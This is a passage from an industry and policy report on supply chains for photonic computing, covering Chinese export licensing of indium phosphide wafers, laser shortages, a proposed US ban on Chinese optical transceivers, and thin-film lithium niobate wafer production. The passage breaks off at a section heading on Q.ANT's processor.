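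The American government had to negotiate instead. Coherent, an American laser maker that buys mainly from AXT, warned of an InP shortage in early May 2026. About a week later its chief executive, Jim Anderson, travelled to China with President Trump's delegation, partly to raise the licence delays. Trade negotiators had also discussed the delays in Seoul before the summit of 14–15 May, according to Creamer Media.

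China began approving another batch of indium phosphide exports in late May. Han (2026) reported in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* that people in the industry considered the relief limited. The timing suggests that the talks helped, though MOFCOM had also approved batches before any summit.

By autumn AXT was selling record amounts but still could not meet demand, and it was rationing supply to all its customers. Its order backlog had grown in one quarter from over $100 million to more than $500 million. Part of the increase came from long-term agreements that customers signed to secure future supply, so the backlog does not mean that AXT was $500 million behind on deliveries.

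One of these agreements reserves capacity at AXT's factory for Lumentum until the end of 2031. SMM's *Lumentum Commits $87 Million to Secure AXT’s InP Wafer Capacity Through 2031* says that AXT would be in material breach if it failed to deliver the agreed minimum. But according to Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal* (2026), individual Chinese export licences for InP last at most one year, and general licences at most three. AXT therefore cannot promise that MOFCOM will keep allowing it to export the wafers throughout the agreement.

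### The laser makers

A laser maker starts with epitaxy, growing the active layers on the substrate. It heats the wafer and passes trimethylindium and other vapours over it, and they react to form crystal layers that can be only a few nanometres thick. The big laser companies do much of this themselves but also send work to specialists, including IntelliEPI and the Taiwanese companies VPEC and LandMark. VPEC and LandMark had trouble getting substrates when AXT's permits were late, and LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026.

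The factory then etches the layers into lasers, adds metal contacts and cuts the wafer into chips. Two types of laser are especially important for the longer links in data centres. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has a modulator on the same chip. The modulator switches the beam by absorbing light when it receives a voltage. A continuous-wave (CW) laser shines steadily, and a separate silicon chip modulates the light.

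The market for EMLs is more concentrated. TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) mentions five suppliers: Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom of the United States, and Mitsubishi and Sumitomo of Japan. Lumentum and Coherent make most of the world's high-speed lasers for data communication, according to Tom's Hardware.

Nvidia has secured much of this production. By December 2025 it had reserved so much EML capacity that new customers faced waits beyond 2027, according to TrendForce. In March 2026 it invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent and received rights to future capacity. Lumentum has sold its output through 2028, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told Reuters. Nvidia's purchases are therefore more likely than American or Japanese export controls to keep a buyer from getting lasers in 2026.

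Washington could nevertheless restrict exports of these lasers to China. The largest suppliers have American headquarters, and the rest are in an allied country that has already coordinated with Washington on chipmaking tools. China is also less advanced at this step. TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* reports that the Chinese company Yuanjie sells EMLs that carry 100 gigabits a second and is preparing faster ones, while Lumentum already has a 200-gigabit design. China would probably catch up sooner in lasers than in EUV lithography, and an American ban would give Chinese laser makers more customers. A ban would also hurt American data centres that buy modules from Chinese assemblers. Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* describes Chinese companies as dominant in finished modules and basic materials but reliant on Western companies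 for the parts in between.

Photonic computers have their own modulators, so they mainly need steady light and could use CW lasers instead of EMLs. More companies can make ordinary CW lasers than EMLs, but Tom's Hardware considers powerful CW lasers harder to build than EMLs.

In September 2026 Lumentum announced a module that emits light in eight slightly different colours, at up to about 250 milliwatts each. It uses about 12 watts of electricity to produce 2 watts of light. Lumentum designed it for optical interconnect, but a photonic computer that puts one input on each colour needs a similar light source. A start-up building such computers would have to buy from the same few factories as Nvidia, with much less money to spend.

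### What the price rise adds to a laser

The average price of a six-inch InP wafer has risen by 250% since the Chinese control began, to $5,000, according to Creamer Media. This implies an earlier price of about $1,430. Global Semi Research estimates that a three-inch wafer might yield only a little over 200 CW lasers of 400 milliwatts each. A six-inch wafer has four times the area, so it should yield at least 800. The substrate for one laser then costs

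$$\frac{\$5{,}000}{800} \approx \$6.25$$

compared with about $1.80 before. The price rise therefore adds less than $5 to a powerful laser.

Even this figure is probably too high. Two hundred lasers from a three-inch wafer allows 23 square millimetres of crystal for each, but a typical laser chip is a few millimetres long and well under a millimetre wide. Either Global Semi Research is assuming that most of the chips fail, or its estimate is too pessimistic. At 1,000 good lasers per three-inch wafer, the substrate would cost $1.25 per laser at today's price.

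An optical transceiver for fast data-centre links sells for hundreds of dollars and connects processors that cost tens of thousands. Buyers could easily absorb another tenfold rise in the wafer price. A wafer shortage would hurt them much more, because each missing six-inch wafer leaves the factory at least 800 lasers short.

Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said that telecom companies used to order lasers by the hundred, whereas Nvidia and the large cloud companies now ask for hundreds of millions. A hundred million powerful lasers would take 500,000 three-inch wafers at the low yield, or 100,000 at the higher one. AXT ships about 300,000 wafers a year in all sizes, to customers who also make many other products. A research programme would need only a small stockpile, but one for the whole data-centre industry would take a large part of world production.

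China also has only a limited view of where its wafers end up. MOFCOM can require an exporter to name the laser factory that buys them, but the factory then cuts each wafer into hundreds or thousands of chips and ships them to module makers around the world. Chinese officials cannot easily tell which data centres use the chips. China could therefore cut off a laser company's wafer supply much more easily than it could keep lasers from a particular AI developer.

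### How much of the shortage comes from the licences

Export licensing caused shortages for AXT's customers in 2025. AXT had customers waiting, its foreign sales depended on when MOFCOM issued licences, and its revenue jumped when the first ones arrived. The licences would have made little difference if the problem had been weak demand or broken furnaces.

But Lumentum was short of capacity too. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) estimates that demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded what it could produce by roughly 30% in 2025. In May 2026 Hurlston put the gap for EMLs at more than 30%, even though Lumentum was increasing output by about half in a year. Lumentum buys its wafers mainly from Sumitomo and JX in Japan, and Sumitomo told Reuters that the Chinese controls had not affected its production.

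In November 2026 AXT was also rationing wafers to its customers inside China, who need no export licence. So the company would not have had enough wafers for everyone even if MOFCOM had approved every export application on the day it arrived.

The boom in AI data centres therefore seems to explain most of the shortage by autumn 2026, while the licences affect who gets the wafers and how far ahead foreign buyers can plan. The licences may also make the shortage look worse than it is. Global Semi Research says that customers worried about permits order extra stock and sign supply agreements early, which pushes orders above consumption. All of this contributes to the 250% rise in wafer prices, and nobody can say how much of it comes from licensing.

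China's export licensing would probably do less damage if other wafer makers had spare capacity. Sumitomo and JX could then replace some of AXT's exports, although laser makers would first have to test the new wafers. With every factory full, even a short delay in granting a licence leaves some buyers with fewer lasers. China's power over InP therefore depends partly on American spending on data centres.

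Forecasts of when the shortage will end have varied widely. In April 2026 the research firm LightCounting expected transceiver shortages to disappear by the end of the year. In November AXT said that demand would exceed any capacity it could add into 2028. AXT and Lumentum both benefit when customers believe supplies will stay short, because that belief encourages them to pay deposits. Still, customers were paying large sums in deposits, and with a few weeks left in the year, LightCounting's forecast looked too optimistic.

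### New suppliers and other lasers

A new InP plant usually takes two to three years to start production, analysts told Reuters, and laser makers then need time to test its wafers. American laser companies are trying to make some of their own substrates, and a large Japanese producer has begun a multi-year expansion.

Larger wafers are a faster way to make more lasers. Coherent's six-inch line produces more than four times as many devices per wafer as its three-inch line, at less than half the cost. Its chief executive said in May 2026 that the company would double its capacity by the end of June and more than double it again by the end of 2027. Lumentum is converting a former gallium arsenide plant in North Carolina, which should start increasing production around 2028.

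These factories need large, nearly flawless substrates, and some of the new supply will come from China. Coherent has signed a letter of intent to buy six-inch substrates from Guangdong Xianrui for its Swiss and Swedish factories between 2027 and 2029, in a deal worth at least $601 million. According to Yicai Global, the two companies still have to settle matters including export licences in a final contract. Lincang Xinyuan Germanium has agreed to supply Applied Optoelectronics, another American company, for five years.

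Xianrui alone plans to produce 40 tonnes of InP crystal a year. At 13 g per three-inch wafer, and again assuming that two-thirds of the crystal goes to waste, that would make about a million wafers, comparable to most estimates of the whole current market. Yunnan Germanium is expanding its annual capacity to 450,000 wafers. If these plans succeed, the market will have more companies and a lower concentration index by company, so foreign buyers will be less vulnerable to a failure at AXT. But MOFCOM will license a larger share of the world's exports, which will make those buyers more vulnerable to its decisions.

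Designers can also use fewer lasers. In silicon photonics, several data channels can share one CW laser, and Nvidia claims that its newest photonic switches need a quarter as many lasers as equivalent links with ordinary transceivers. But each shared laser must be more powerful, which requires a larger chip and leaves fewer working chips per wafer. The saving in InP is therefore smaller than the saving in lasers, and Global Semi Research thinks it could disappear.

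The quantum-dot laser would be a more thorough replacement. Its active layers contain islands of indium arsenide a few tens of nanometres across, which manufacturers can grow on gallium arsenide even though the two materials have different atomic spacing. Electrons trapped in the islands emit light at around 1.3 micrometres. The islands also make the laser less sensitive to heat and crystal defects, and researchers have grown such lasers directly on silicon.

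QD Laser of Japan sells quantum-dot lasers, but no supplier makes them in nearly the volumes data centres require. The lasers are also less suitable for links at 1.55 micrometres. Photonic computers could be a good early use, since their designers can choose the wavelength and mostly need a steady beam. The lasers would still need gallium arsenide wafers. Chinese exporters need licences for these too, but manufacturers in Germany and Japan can also supply them.

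## Optical transceivers: Chinese manufacturing and the proposed US import ban

Many of the lasers used in AI data centres go into plug-in modules called optical transceivers. Chinese companies make more than half of these modules but rely on American and Japanese suppliers for some of the parts that are hardest to make. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, was drafting a ban on new Chinese models. The outcome could also affect photonic computing, because transceiver factories already do some of the work needed to build a photonic computer.

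### Inside the module

An electrical signal enters the module from a switch, the machine that routes data between racks of processors. Wiring blurs fast signals, so a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the pulses. A driver chip then amplifies them for the modulator, and lenses direct the modulated laser beam into the fibre. At the other end, a photodetector turns the light into a faint current, an amplifier strengthens it, and another DSP recovers the bits. Each module also has a small microcontroller that sets the laser, controls the DSP and communicates with the switch.

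The DSP uses about half of the module's power, according to Quinn. Innolight estimates that passive optics, which guide light without a power supply, make up 10–20% of the cost of materials. They include lenses, filters and the isolators that keep reflected light out of the laser.

| Part | Main sources |
|---|---|
| Laser | United States and Japan for the fastest types; China for a growing share of others |
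| Modulator | On the laser chip, or on a silicon chip from a foundry in Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or the United States |
| Photodetector | United States, Japan, Taiwan and China, or on the same silicon chip as the modulator |
| DSP | American designers, chiefly Broadcom and Marvell, using Taiwanese foundries |
| Driver and amplifier chips | Mostly American designers |
| Microcontroller | Many suppliers in the United States, Europe and China |
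| Passive optics | Mostly China, with some isolator crystals from Japan and the United States |
| Assembly and testing | Mostly China, Thailand and Malaysia |

The digital signal processor (DSP) is probably the hardest part for a Chinese module maker to replace. The US government already restricts exports of other advanced chips from the same foundries, so it could write a similar rule for DSPs. But such a rule would also soon leave American data centres short of modules, because they buy so many from China.

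### Why the published market shares differ

Chinese manufacturers have about 56% of world capacity in 2026, according to a TrendForce figure cited in Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*. The article's subheading applies this share to co-packaged optics, a newer design, but TrendForce was describing optical modules in general. *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another research firm, Counterpoint, puts the Chinese share of supply at nearly two thirds.

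These figures measure different things. Capacity is what factories could make, and a company whose factories are busier than its competitors' will have a larger share of sales than of capacity. Counterpoint's estimate also depends on whether one counts modules or money. Fusion Worldwide's *Chinese Optical Transceiver Ban* gives the firm's split as about two thirds of units but only 60% of revenue from data communication. Dividing each group's share of revenue by its share of units allows a rough comparison of average prices:

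$$\frac{60/66.7}{40/33.3} \approx 0.75$$

Chinese modules therefore sell for about a quarter less, on average, than modules from elsewhere. Chinese companies may charge less for the same product, sell more of the slower types, or both.

The lowest published figure, 27%, is for Zhongji Innolight's share of data-centre transceivers alone, according to Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026). Innolight is the world's largest transceiver vendor, and Eoptolink is the second-largest in China. If no other company exceeds 27%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by company is at most about 2,550. By country, the index is at least 3,136, because China's share of at least 56% contributes 56² on its own. LightCounting, another research firm, counts seven Chinese companies among the top ten. Buyers can replace Innolight with another supplier fairly easily, but they have far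 fewer choices if they want to avoid Chinese companies altogether.

It is also unclear what makes a module Chinese. The Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink have factories in Thailand, while the American company Coherent has factories in China. Counting modules by who owns the manufacturer therefore gives a different result from counting them by where they are made, and regulators would have to choose one definition for a ban.

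### From the component rule to the draft ban

Equipment that emits radio energy generally needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. Transceivers contain fast digital electronics, which emit some radio energy as a side effect, so the FCC has authority over them. A 2021 law bars it from authorising equipment on its Covered List, which contains products that Congress or security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. At first the list covered products from particular companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign-made products: drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robots.

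On 22 July 2026 the FCC extended the ban to certain components. Its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) prohibits new authorisations for devices that contain "logic-bearing hardware components" from a listed company, if the FCC would have refused to authorise the device had that company made it. The definition covers digital parts that generate and use timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, which easily includes a transceiver's DSP and microcontroller but excludes its lenses.

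This rule does not affect most Chinese transceivers, because the Covered List does not name the largest vendors. Lee and Cheng (2026) reached the same conclusion in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. The rule would affect an Innolight module if it contained a chip from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, but not because Innolight had assembled it.

The rule took effect on 13 October. According to Pillsbury, the FCC exempted applications already filed. On 22 October it announced its first enforcement action, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with HiSilicon chips. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) says no complete list exists of the companies whose components trigger the ban. Huawei's 2023 filing on its subsidiaries did not mention HiSilicon. Device makers therefore have to trace their chips themselves, which may be hard for a transceiver maker whose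 suppliers will not name their own suppliers.

In the same order, the FCC declined to ban components from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, citing a lack of support in the comments it received. It also acknowledged that it cannot add anything to the Covered List on its own initiative. A ban on Chinese transceivers as a category would therefore need a security finding from another part of the government.

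Reuters reported on 4 August that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Its sources said officials wanted the rule in force by the end of the year but might still change or abandon it. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the next day, and Coherent's rose 17% over the week. TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026) quotes Innolight as saying the FCC had not issued any relevant document.

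The ban might apply to all foreign-made modules, whether or not they come from China. For the earlier categories, Quinn explains, the FCC counted a product as foreign if it was made outside the United States or with mostly foreign content. The same test would cover modules that American companies assemble in Malaysia or Thailand. Manufacturers could apply for a temporary exemption, which requires a plan to move production to the United States. By late November 2026, 71 companies had received one for products in the existing categories, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026), and the average review took 24 days. American companies with foreign factories would probably get exemptions more easily than Innolight, which the Pentagon put on its list of Chinese military companies in June. Innolight disputes that listing.

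Under the proposed ban, data centres could keep their installed modules and continue buying models that the FCC has already authorised, so the ban's effect would grow as buyers moved to faster generations. But authorised products in a banned category must stay identical unless the FCC grants a waiver. This rule could cause problems much sooner during a laser shortage, because a module maker might need permission to redesign an old model around another company's laser. The FCC has granted such waivers to router makers.

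The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include large cloud and optics companies, asked the FCC on 13 August to keep transceivers off the list, warning that supply disruptions would slow data-centre construction. Counterpoint analyst Neil Shah similarly argued that cloud companies would pay more for modules and that their expensive AI processors would be idle more of the time. CCIA (2026), another trade association, objected in September to the cost of the FCC's wider plans for the Covered List. Quinn found that no individual cloud, switch or optics company had filed comments about transceivers by 21 September.

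Industry opponents have also claimed that compliance could take a decade. That seems too long if companies only have to move final assembly, because Chinese and American manufacturers already run large factories in South-East Asia. A decade is more believable if companies must make most of a module's content in the United States, because lasers are already scarce and new InP plants take years to build.

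On 17 November Reuters reported that the ban was going ahead. Eight days later, Steptoe's list of product categories the FCC had added still did not include transceivers.

### Spying and sabotage

The officials who spoke to Reuters in August were worried about stolen data, malware and disrupted service. A transceiver would be a poor tool for stealing data. Quinn says large cloud companies encrypt traffic before it reaches the module. Microsoft claims to do this by default for all traffic within and between the regions of its Azure cloud service. Without the keys, the module could not read the data, but it could measure when data passes and how much, which might show that a training run was under way.

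Encryption may be less complete inside a training cluster, where some operators leave traffic between GPUs unencrypted to avoid delays. A spy would still have to get the data out. An 800-gigabit-per-second module carries 100 gigabytes every second, so it would fill one megabyte of hidden memory in 10 microseconds. The module has no management connection to the outside world, and anything it added to the light would go to the machine at the other end of the fibre.

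Malware would have to reach the switch first. The switch reads the module's memory, and a malicious module could supply data that exploits a bug in the switch's software. Quinn says nobody has documented such an attack through a transceiver.

The FCC argues that a compromised chip can undermine encryption and that antivirus software is unlikely to detect it. That is a good argument about a processor that handles keys or unencrypted data, but a much weaker one about a chip that receives only encrypted data. The commission's definition of a logic-bearing component does not distinguish between the two kinds of chip.

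Sabotage is more plausible, because the module would only have to stop working. A hidden circuit in the microcontroller could switch off the laser after a rare event, such as a sudden rise in temperature. Security researchers simulated a subtle malicious change to a chip in 2013, and others later built one into a working chip. No hidden implant in commercial computing hardware has been publicly confirmed.

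Operators routinely deal with single failed modules. If thousands failed together, they could stop a training run in which the GPUs must exchange results at every step. The operator could resume from a saved copy only after replacing the modules, and might have to buy the replacements from the same few companies. An attacker could program the modules in advance to fail on a set date, or hide the instruction to fail in a firmware update that operators install themselves. The attack would probably work only once, and Chinese module makers would lose their foreign customers. China would be more likely to take that risk in a war than in a trade dispute.

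Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech*. He is right about the risk of sabotage, but a ban on new Chinese models would be a clumsy way to address it, because it would leave every installed module in place and block new ones even if their DSP and microcontroller came from trusted suppliers. The government could instead set requirements for those chips and their firmware. Operators could also use different vendors' modules on parallel links, so that a fault in one vendor's products would not take down every link.

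### Retaliation through indium phosphide

China has said that it will respond to a ban if necessary. On 22 November its commerce ministry also warned of "necessary measures" over a different FCC decision, which restricts Chinese telecom companies' access to American phone numbers. Head Topics' *Beijing Condemns FCC Order Cutting Chinese Telecoms From US Phone Numbers* (2026) notes that the ministry did not specify the measures.

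Restricting exports of indium phosphide (InP) would be an obvious way for China to retaliate against a US ban on its optical transceivers. Investors expected Coherent to gain from a ban, but the company depends on InP wafers that AXT supplies from Beijing. A ban would increase data centres' demand for Coherent's modules while giving China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) a reason to slow AXT's export licences.

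China would also lose much less money by withholding wafers than by withholding modules. Even at its record pace, AXT would sell only about $220 million of InP in a year, while Innolight alone had revenue of about 24 billion yuan, or $3.3 billion, in 2024.

But Chinese module makers buy lasers from American and Japanese companies, so a severe wafer shortage would affect them too. Washington could also respond by restricting DSPs or the fastest lasers. That threat will probably weaken as China builds more laser factories. Chinese companies had 16% of world capacity for the main types of data-centre laser in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports a forecast of almost 28% for 2028.

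For now, each government could disrupt the other country's module makers within months, but replacing the missing parts would take years. The import ban itself would give Washington no new power over Chinese AI developers, because they could still buy all the modules they wanted, perhaps more cheaply if Innolight lost American customers.

### What carries over to photonic computers

A company that makes millions of transceivers has experience that would be useful in building photonic computers. One example is fibre alignment. Machines move each fibre in tiny steps until the most light gets through, then glue it in place. For two identical round beams of radius $w$ whose centres are a distance $d$ apart, the fraction of light that crosses is

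$$\eta = e^{-d^2/w^2}$$

In an ordinary fibre the beam has a radius of about 4.6 micrometres, so an alignment error of 1 micrometre loses only 5% of the light. At the edge of a photonic chip, where the beam may have a radius of 1.5 micrometres, the same error loses 36%. Engineers who can keep the error well below a micrometre on a fast production line would be valuable to any company making photonic computers.

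Packaging experience should carry over too, because transceiver modules and photonic processors both place lasers, photonic chips and electronic chips close together and need cooling. Large module makers also have long-term relationships with laser suppliers, which a start-up would struggle to match during a shortage. Their experience of testing in volume is useful, but a photonic processor can have thousands of adjustable elements that each need calibration, while a module may have eight modulators.

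Designing an analogue computer takes different skills from designing a transceiver. Most fast transceivers use four levels of brightness to send two bits at a time. To represent an 8-bit number directly, a photonic computer needs 256 levels. That means dividing the same range of brightness into 255 steps instead of three, which makes each step 85 times smaller. A link can also send extra bits that allow the receiver to correct errors, but noise in an analogue calculation directly affects the answer.

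The converters between digital numbers and analogue signals are another gap. Transceivers contain very fast converters, but these are inside the DSP, which Innolight buys as a finished chip, so the expertise belongs mostly to companies like Broadcom and Marvell. A photonic computer also needs software that divides a neural network into pieces that fit the hardware and corrects for parts that drift with temperature. Module makers have little reason to write such software.

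Chinese photonic-computing companies seem to draw more on university research than on module makers. The best-known is Lightelligence in Shanghai, whose founder, Yichen Shen, worked on optical neural networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with Nicholas Harris, later a co-founder of Lightmatter. Lightelligence published a paper in *Nature* in 2025 on a processor that has more than 16,000 photonic components and multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix. Another Shanghai company, Turing Quantum, grew out of research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A group at Tsinghua University reported the Taichi photonic chip in *Science* in 2024.

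Lightelligence and Lightmatter have both gone on to sell optical interconnect, which has more customers than photonic computing. This suggests that photonic computing may depend on the transceiver market for money as well as manufacturing skills. The evidence comes from only a few companies, but it suggests that China's transceiver industry would help the country more with mass-producing a successful photonic computer than with inventing one.

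### What co-packaged optics would change

Co-packaged optics puts the parts that convert between electricity and light in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal travels a much shorter distance, so the system uses less power to clean it up. The lasers usually stay in a separate plug-in unit. Repairs are more expensive because a technician cannot simply swap out a faulty module.

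Co-packaging moves much of the assembly from module makers to companies that package chips. Nvidia uses TSMC's technology for its co-packaged switches, so part of the work that Innolight does for an ordinary link moves to Taiwan. Chinese companies can still supply components, and Nvidia's announced partners include TFC, a Chinese maker of passive optics. Chinese companies could also assemble the separate laser units if they could buy enough high-power lasers.

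Near-packaged optics would be better for Innolight and Eoptolink. It places the optical parts on the circuit board a few centimetres from the switch chip, so module makers could build them as separate units and keep more of their current business. Tom's Hardware expects a ban on new transceiver models to cover both designs, but whether it does will depend on definitions the FCC had not published. An optical unit inside a Taiwanese switch might not count as a Chinese transceiver, even if it contained Chinese parts.

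Co-packaged optics is also closer to photonic computing than plug-in modules are, because co-packaged optics and photonic computers both put a photonic chip next to a large electronic chip in one package. If data centres adopt co-packaged optics widely, TSMC and other chip packagers will gain the manufacturing experience most useful for photonic computers, and China's lead in plug-in modules will matter less.

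## Thin-film lithium niobate wafers

A photonic computer needs modulators, parts that can change light quickly and precisely. Silicon, the usual material for photonic chips, is not very good at this, so some companies use lithium niobate, an artificial crystal of lithium, niobium and oxygen. Telecom companies have used thick pieces of it in modulators for decades. Newer chips use thin-film lithium niobate (TFLN), a layer less than a micrometre thick on an insulated silicon wafer. Many companies can grow the crystal and an increasing number can make TFLN chips, but few can make the wafers those chips are made from.

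### How a voltage controls the light

The refractive index of a material measures how much it slows light down. In lithium niobate an electric field changes the index slightly, which physicists call the electro-optic effect:

$$\Delta n = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^3 r E$$

Here $n$ is the refractive index, $E$ is the electric field and $r$ is the electro-optic coefficient, the strength of the material's response to the field. Q.ANT's *The Power of Lithium Niobate Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025), a brochure from the German photonic-computing company, gives lithium niobate an index of about 2.2 and a coefficient of 31 picometres per volt. A field of 1 volt per micrometre therefore changes the index by less than 0.0002. But a centimetre of crystal holds thousands of wavelengths of light, so the effect adds up to a noticeable shift in phase, the position of the wave's peaks and troughs.

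Most lithium niobate modulators split a beam into two arms, shift the phase in one and rejoin them. All the light comes out if the two waves are in step, and none does if one is half a wavelength behind. For a phase difference $\Delta\varphi$, the fraction of light that gets through is $\cos^2(\Delta\varphi/2)$, so a voltage can set any brightness between full and zero. Two modulators in a row multiply these fractions, so if the first lets through 50% of the light and the second 40%, 20% comes out.

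The voltage needed for a half-wavelength shift in one arm is, ideally,

$$V = \frac{\lambda d}{n^3 r L}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ the distance between the electrodes and $L$ their length. In an older modulator, made from a thick crystal, the light spreads over roughly 10 micrometres. The electrodes have to stay clear of it, because metal absorbs light. Suppose they are 20 micrometres apart and 1 centimetre long. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, the modulator needs about 9.4 volts.

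*Recent development in integrated Lithium niobate photonics* (2024) explains that the glass above and below a thin film has a much lower refractive index, which confines the light to less than a micrometre. The electrodes can then be perhaps 5 micrometres apart, which lowers the voltage to 2.3 volts. The energy needed to charge a given pair of electrodes rises with the square of the voltage, so a quarter of the voltage takes a sixteenth of the energy. Thin-film modulators can also run at more than 100 gigahertz, according to Daigle (2026) in *Wafer-production contract for high-speed comms signed between AFRL and Raytheon*.

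Real chips do worse than this ideal. In March 2025, Q.ANT's modulators needed 6 volts for a length of 1 centimetre, even with opposite voltages on the two arms, which should halve the voltage needed. The company aimed to reduce this to below 3 volts by the end of 2027. It orients its crystal so that modulators can point in any direction on the chip, which may increase the voltage they need.

A designer can also lower the voltage by making the modulator longer, but this takes up more of the wafer. The larger of two circuits in Q.ANT's brochure has 112 adjustable elements on a chip of 218 square millimetres, or about 2 square millimetres per element. Photonic computing therefore uses a lot of wafer area for each parallel operation, and partly offsets this by running fast.

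### From crystal to wafer

Manufacturers grow lithium niobate crystals from a melt of lithium and niobium oxides at about 1,250°C. They dip a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull it upwards while rotating it, so that the liquid solidifies on it. Larger crystals are harder to grow because the boundary between liquid and solid is wider and harder to keep stable. China Daily's *World's first 12-inch lithium niobate crystal developed in Shandong* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Hengyuan grew an optical-grade crystal 12 inches across in 2024. Factories currently make TFLN chips on 6- or 8-inch wafers, so crystal size does not limit them.

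The manufacturer saws the crystal into wafers and polishes them, then uses ion slicing to make the thin film. A machine fires helium ions into one face of the wafer, and nearly all of them stop at the same depth, leaving a weak layer about half a micrometre down. The manufacturer places this face against a silicon wafer covered in silicon dioxide. If both surfaces are smooth and clean enough, they stick together without glue. The manufacturer then heats the pair until the helium gathers into bubbles that split the crystal along the weak layer. A thin film stays on the silicon wafer, and the manufacturer can polish the rest of the crystal and use it again. More heating repairs some of the damage from the ions, and a final polish smooths the film.

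UniversityWafer's *High-Performance LNOI and X-LN Thin Film Substrates*, a sales page, describes a typical wafer as 500 nanometres of lithium niobate on 2 micrometres of oxide on half a millimetre of silicon. The lithium niobate film on a 6-inch wafer weighs about 0.04 grams, so withholding lithium or niobium would not be a practical way to stop anyone from making these chips.

Bonding and splitting are the hard steps. A speck of dust can leave a gap several millimetres wide between the wafers. Lithium niobate also expands much more than silicon when it gets hot. Along one direction in the crystal the difference is about 12 parts per million for each degree, so for a 150 mm wafer heated by 200°C the mismatch is

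$$150\ \text{mm} \times 200 \times 12 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.36\ \text{mm}$$

This is hundreds of times the thickness of the film and can bend or crack the wafers before the film splits off. The film must also be very even, because its thickness affects the speed of the light and therefore its phase.

An American defence contract supports the view that slicing is the scarce skill. RTX (2026), the parent company of Raytheon, announced that the US Air Force's research laboratory had hired Raytheon to set up American production of TFLN wafers. The wafers will come from Gooch & Housego (G&H), a British company. Its Cleveland plant already grows crystals and makes ordinary wafers from them, but G&H needed Raytheon's help with ion slicing.

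### Crystals, wafers and chips

Many companies make lithium niobate crystals. MarketPublishers' *Global Lithium Niobate Single Crystal Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* names ten major producers, including Shin-Etsu, Sumitomo Metal Mining, Koike and Yamaju Ceramics in Japan and CETC and CASTECH in China. The source is an advertisement for a market study and is weak evidence for market shares, but a long list of producers is plausible because makers of radio filters for mobile phones have bought the crystal in large quantities for years.

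The best-known supplier of the wafers is NanoLN, a company in Jinan, China, whose chief technology officer, Hui Hu, is also a professor at Shandong University. NanoLN joined a panel at an industry forum in San Diego in March 2024. AFR, a Chinese optics company that helped organise the forum, lists five of the panel's companies as chip makers, two as transceiver makers and only NanoLN as a wafer maker.

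The members of ELENA, a European Union research project, made the same point more bluntly in June 2025. According to *LASER 2025* (2025), a trade-fair report on Optics.org, they said the industry had relied on "a single commercial supplier outside the EU". They presumably meant NanoLN. The claim is probably a little too strong, since NGK Insulators in Japan and Novel Si in Shanghai also make these wafers, and the project had a reason to emphasise Europe's dependence. Reliable market shares are not public, so nobody can calculate a meaningful Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

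The ELENA project ended with a European supplier of thin-film lithium niobate (TFLN) wafers. CORDIS's *European electro-optic and nonlinear PIC platform based on lithium niobate*, the EU's record of the project, says that Europe previously had no source of these wafers and no foundry that would make TFLN chips for outside customers. The French company Soitec now makes 6-inch wafers, and the Swiss foundry CCRAFT plans to use them. The project cost about €5 million, compared with the billions spent on EUV lithography. The cost was low partly because Soitec already used a very similar method in its main business, slicing thin films of silicon.

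Even so, Amir Ghadimi, a co-founder of the Swiss chip company Lightium, put the supply of wafers in volume first among the industry's challenges at the same trade fair. In the United States, G&H was due to start producing small quantities in early 2026. Cushman notes in *Raytheon, G&H to develop US source for key material for defence applications* that the contract's value is not public, so it is hard to tell how much production the Air Force has paid for.

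More companies make the chips. The American company HyperLight designs its own and has them manufactured in Taiwan. Evertiq's *HyperLight, UMC, Wavetek to bolster TFLN production* (2026) describes a 6-inch line at the foundry Wavetek that customers have approved for volume production. Wavetek's parent company, UMC, is adding an 8-inch line. CCRAFT wants to make millions of chips a year but will probably not reach that volume before 2028. Quantum Computing Inc. opened a TFLN foundry in Arizona in 2025, and Fraunhofer IOF, a German research institute, offers shared production runs (*Lithium niobate integrated optics*).

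| Stage | China | Japan | Europe | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals | Hengyuan, CETC, CASTECH | Shin-Etsu, Sumitomo Metal Mining, Koike, Yamaju | | G&H | |
| Thin-film wafers | NanoLN, Novel Si | NGK Insulators | Soitec | G&H, in small quantities | |
| Chips | Liobate, Ori-Chip, CHIPX | Fujitsu Optical Components | Q.ANT, CCRAFT, Lightium | HyperLight (design), Quantum Computing Inc. | Wavetek, UMC |

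Most of these chips are for optical interconnect. Among the companies in the table, Q.ANT has gone furthest in using the material for AI calculations.

### Q.ANT's processor and its wafers

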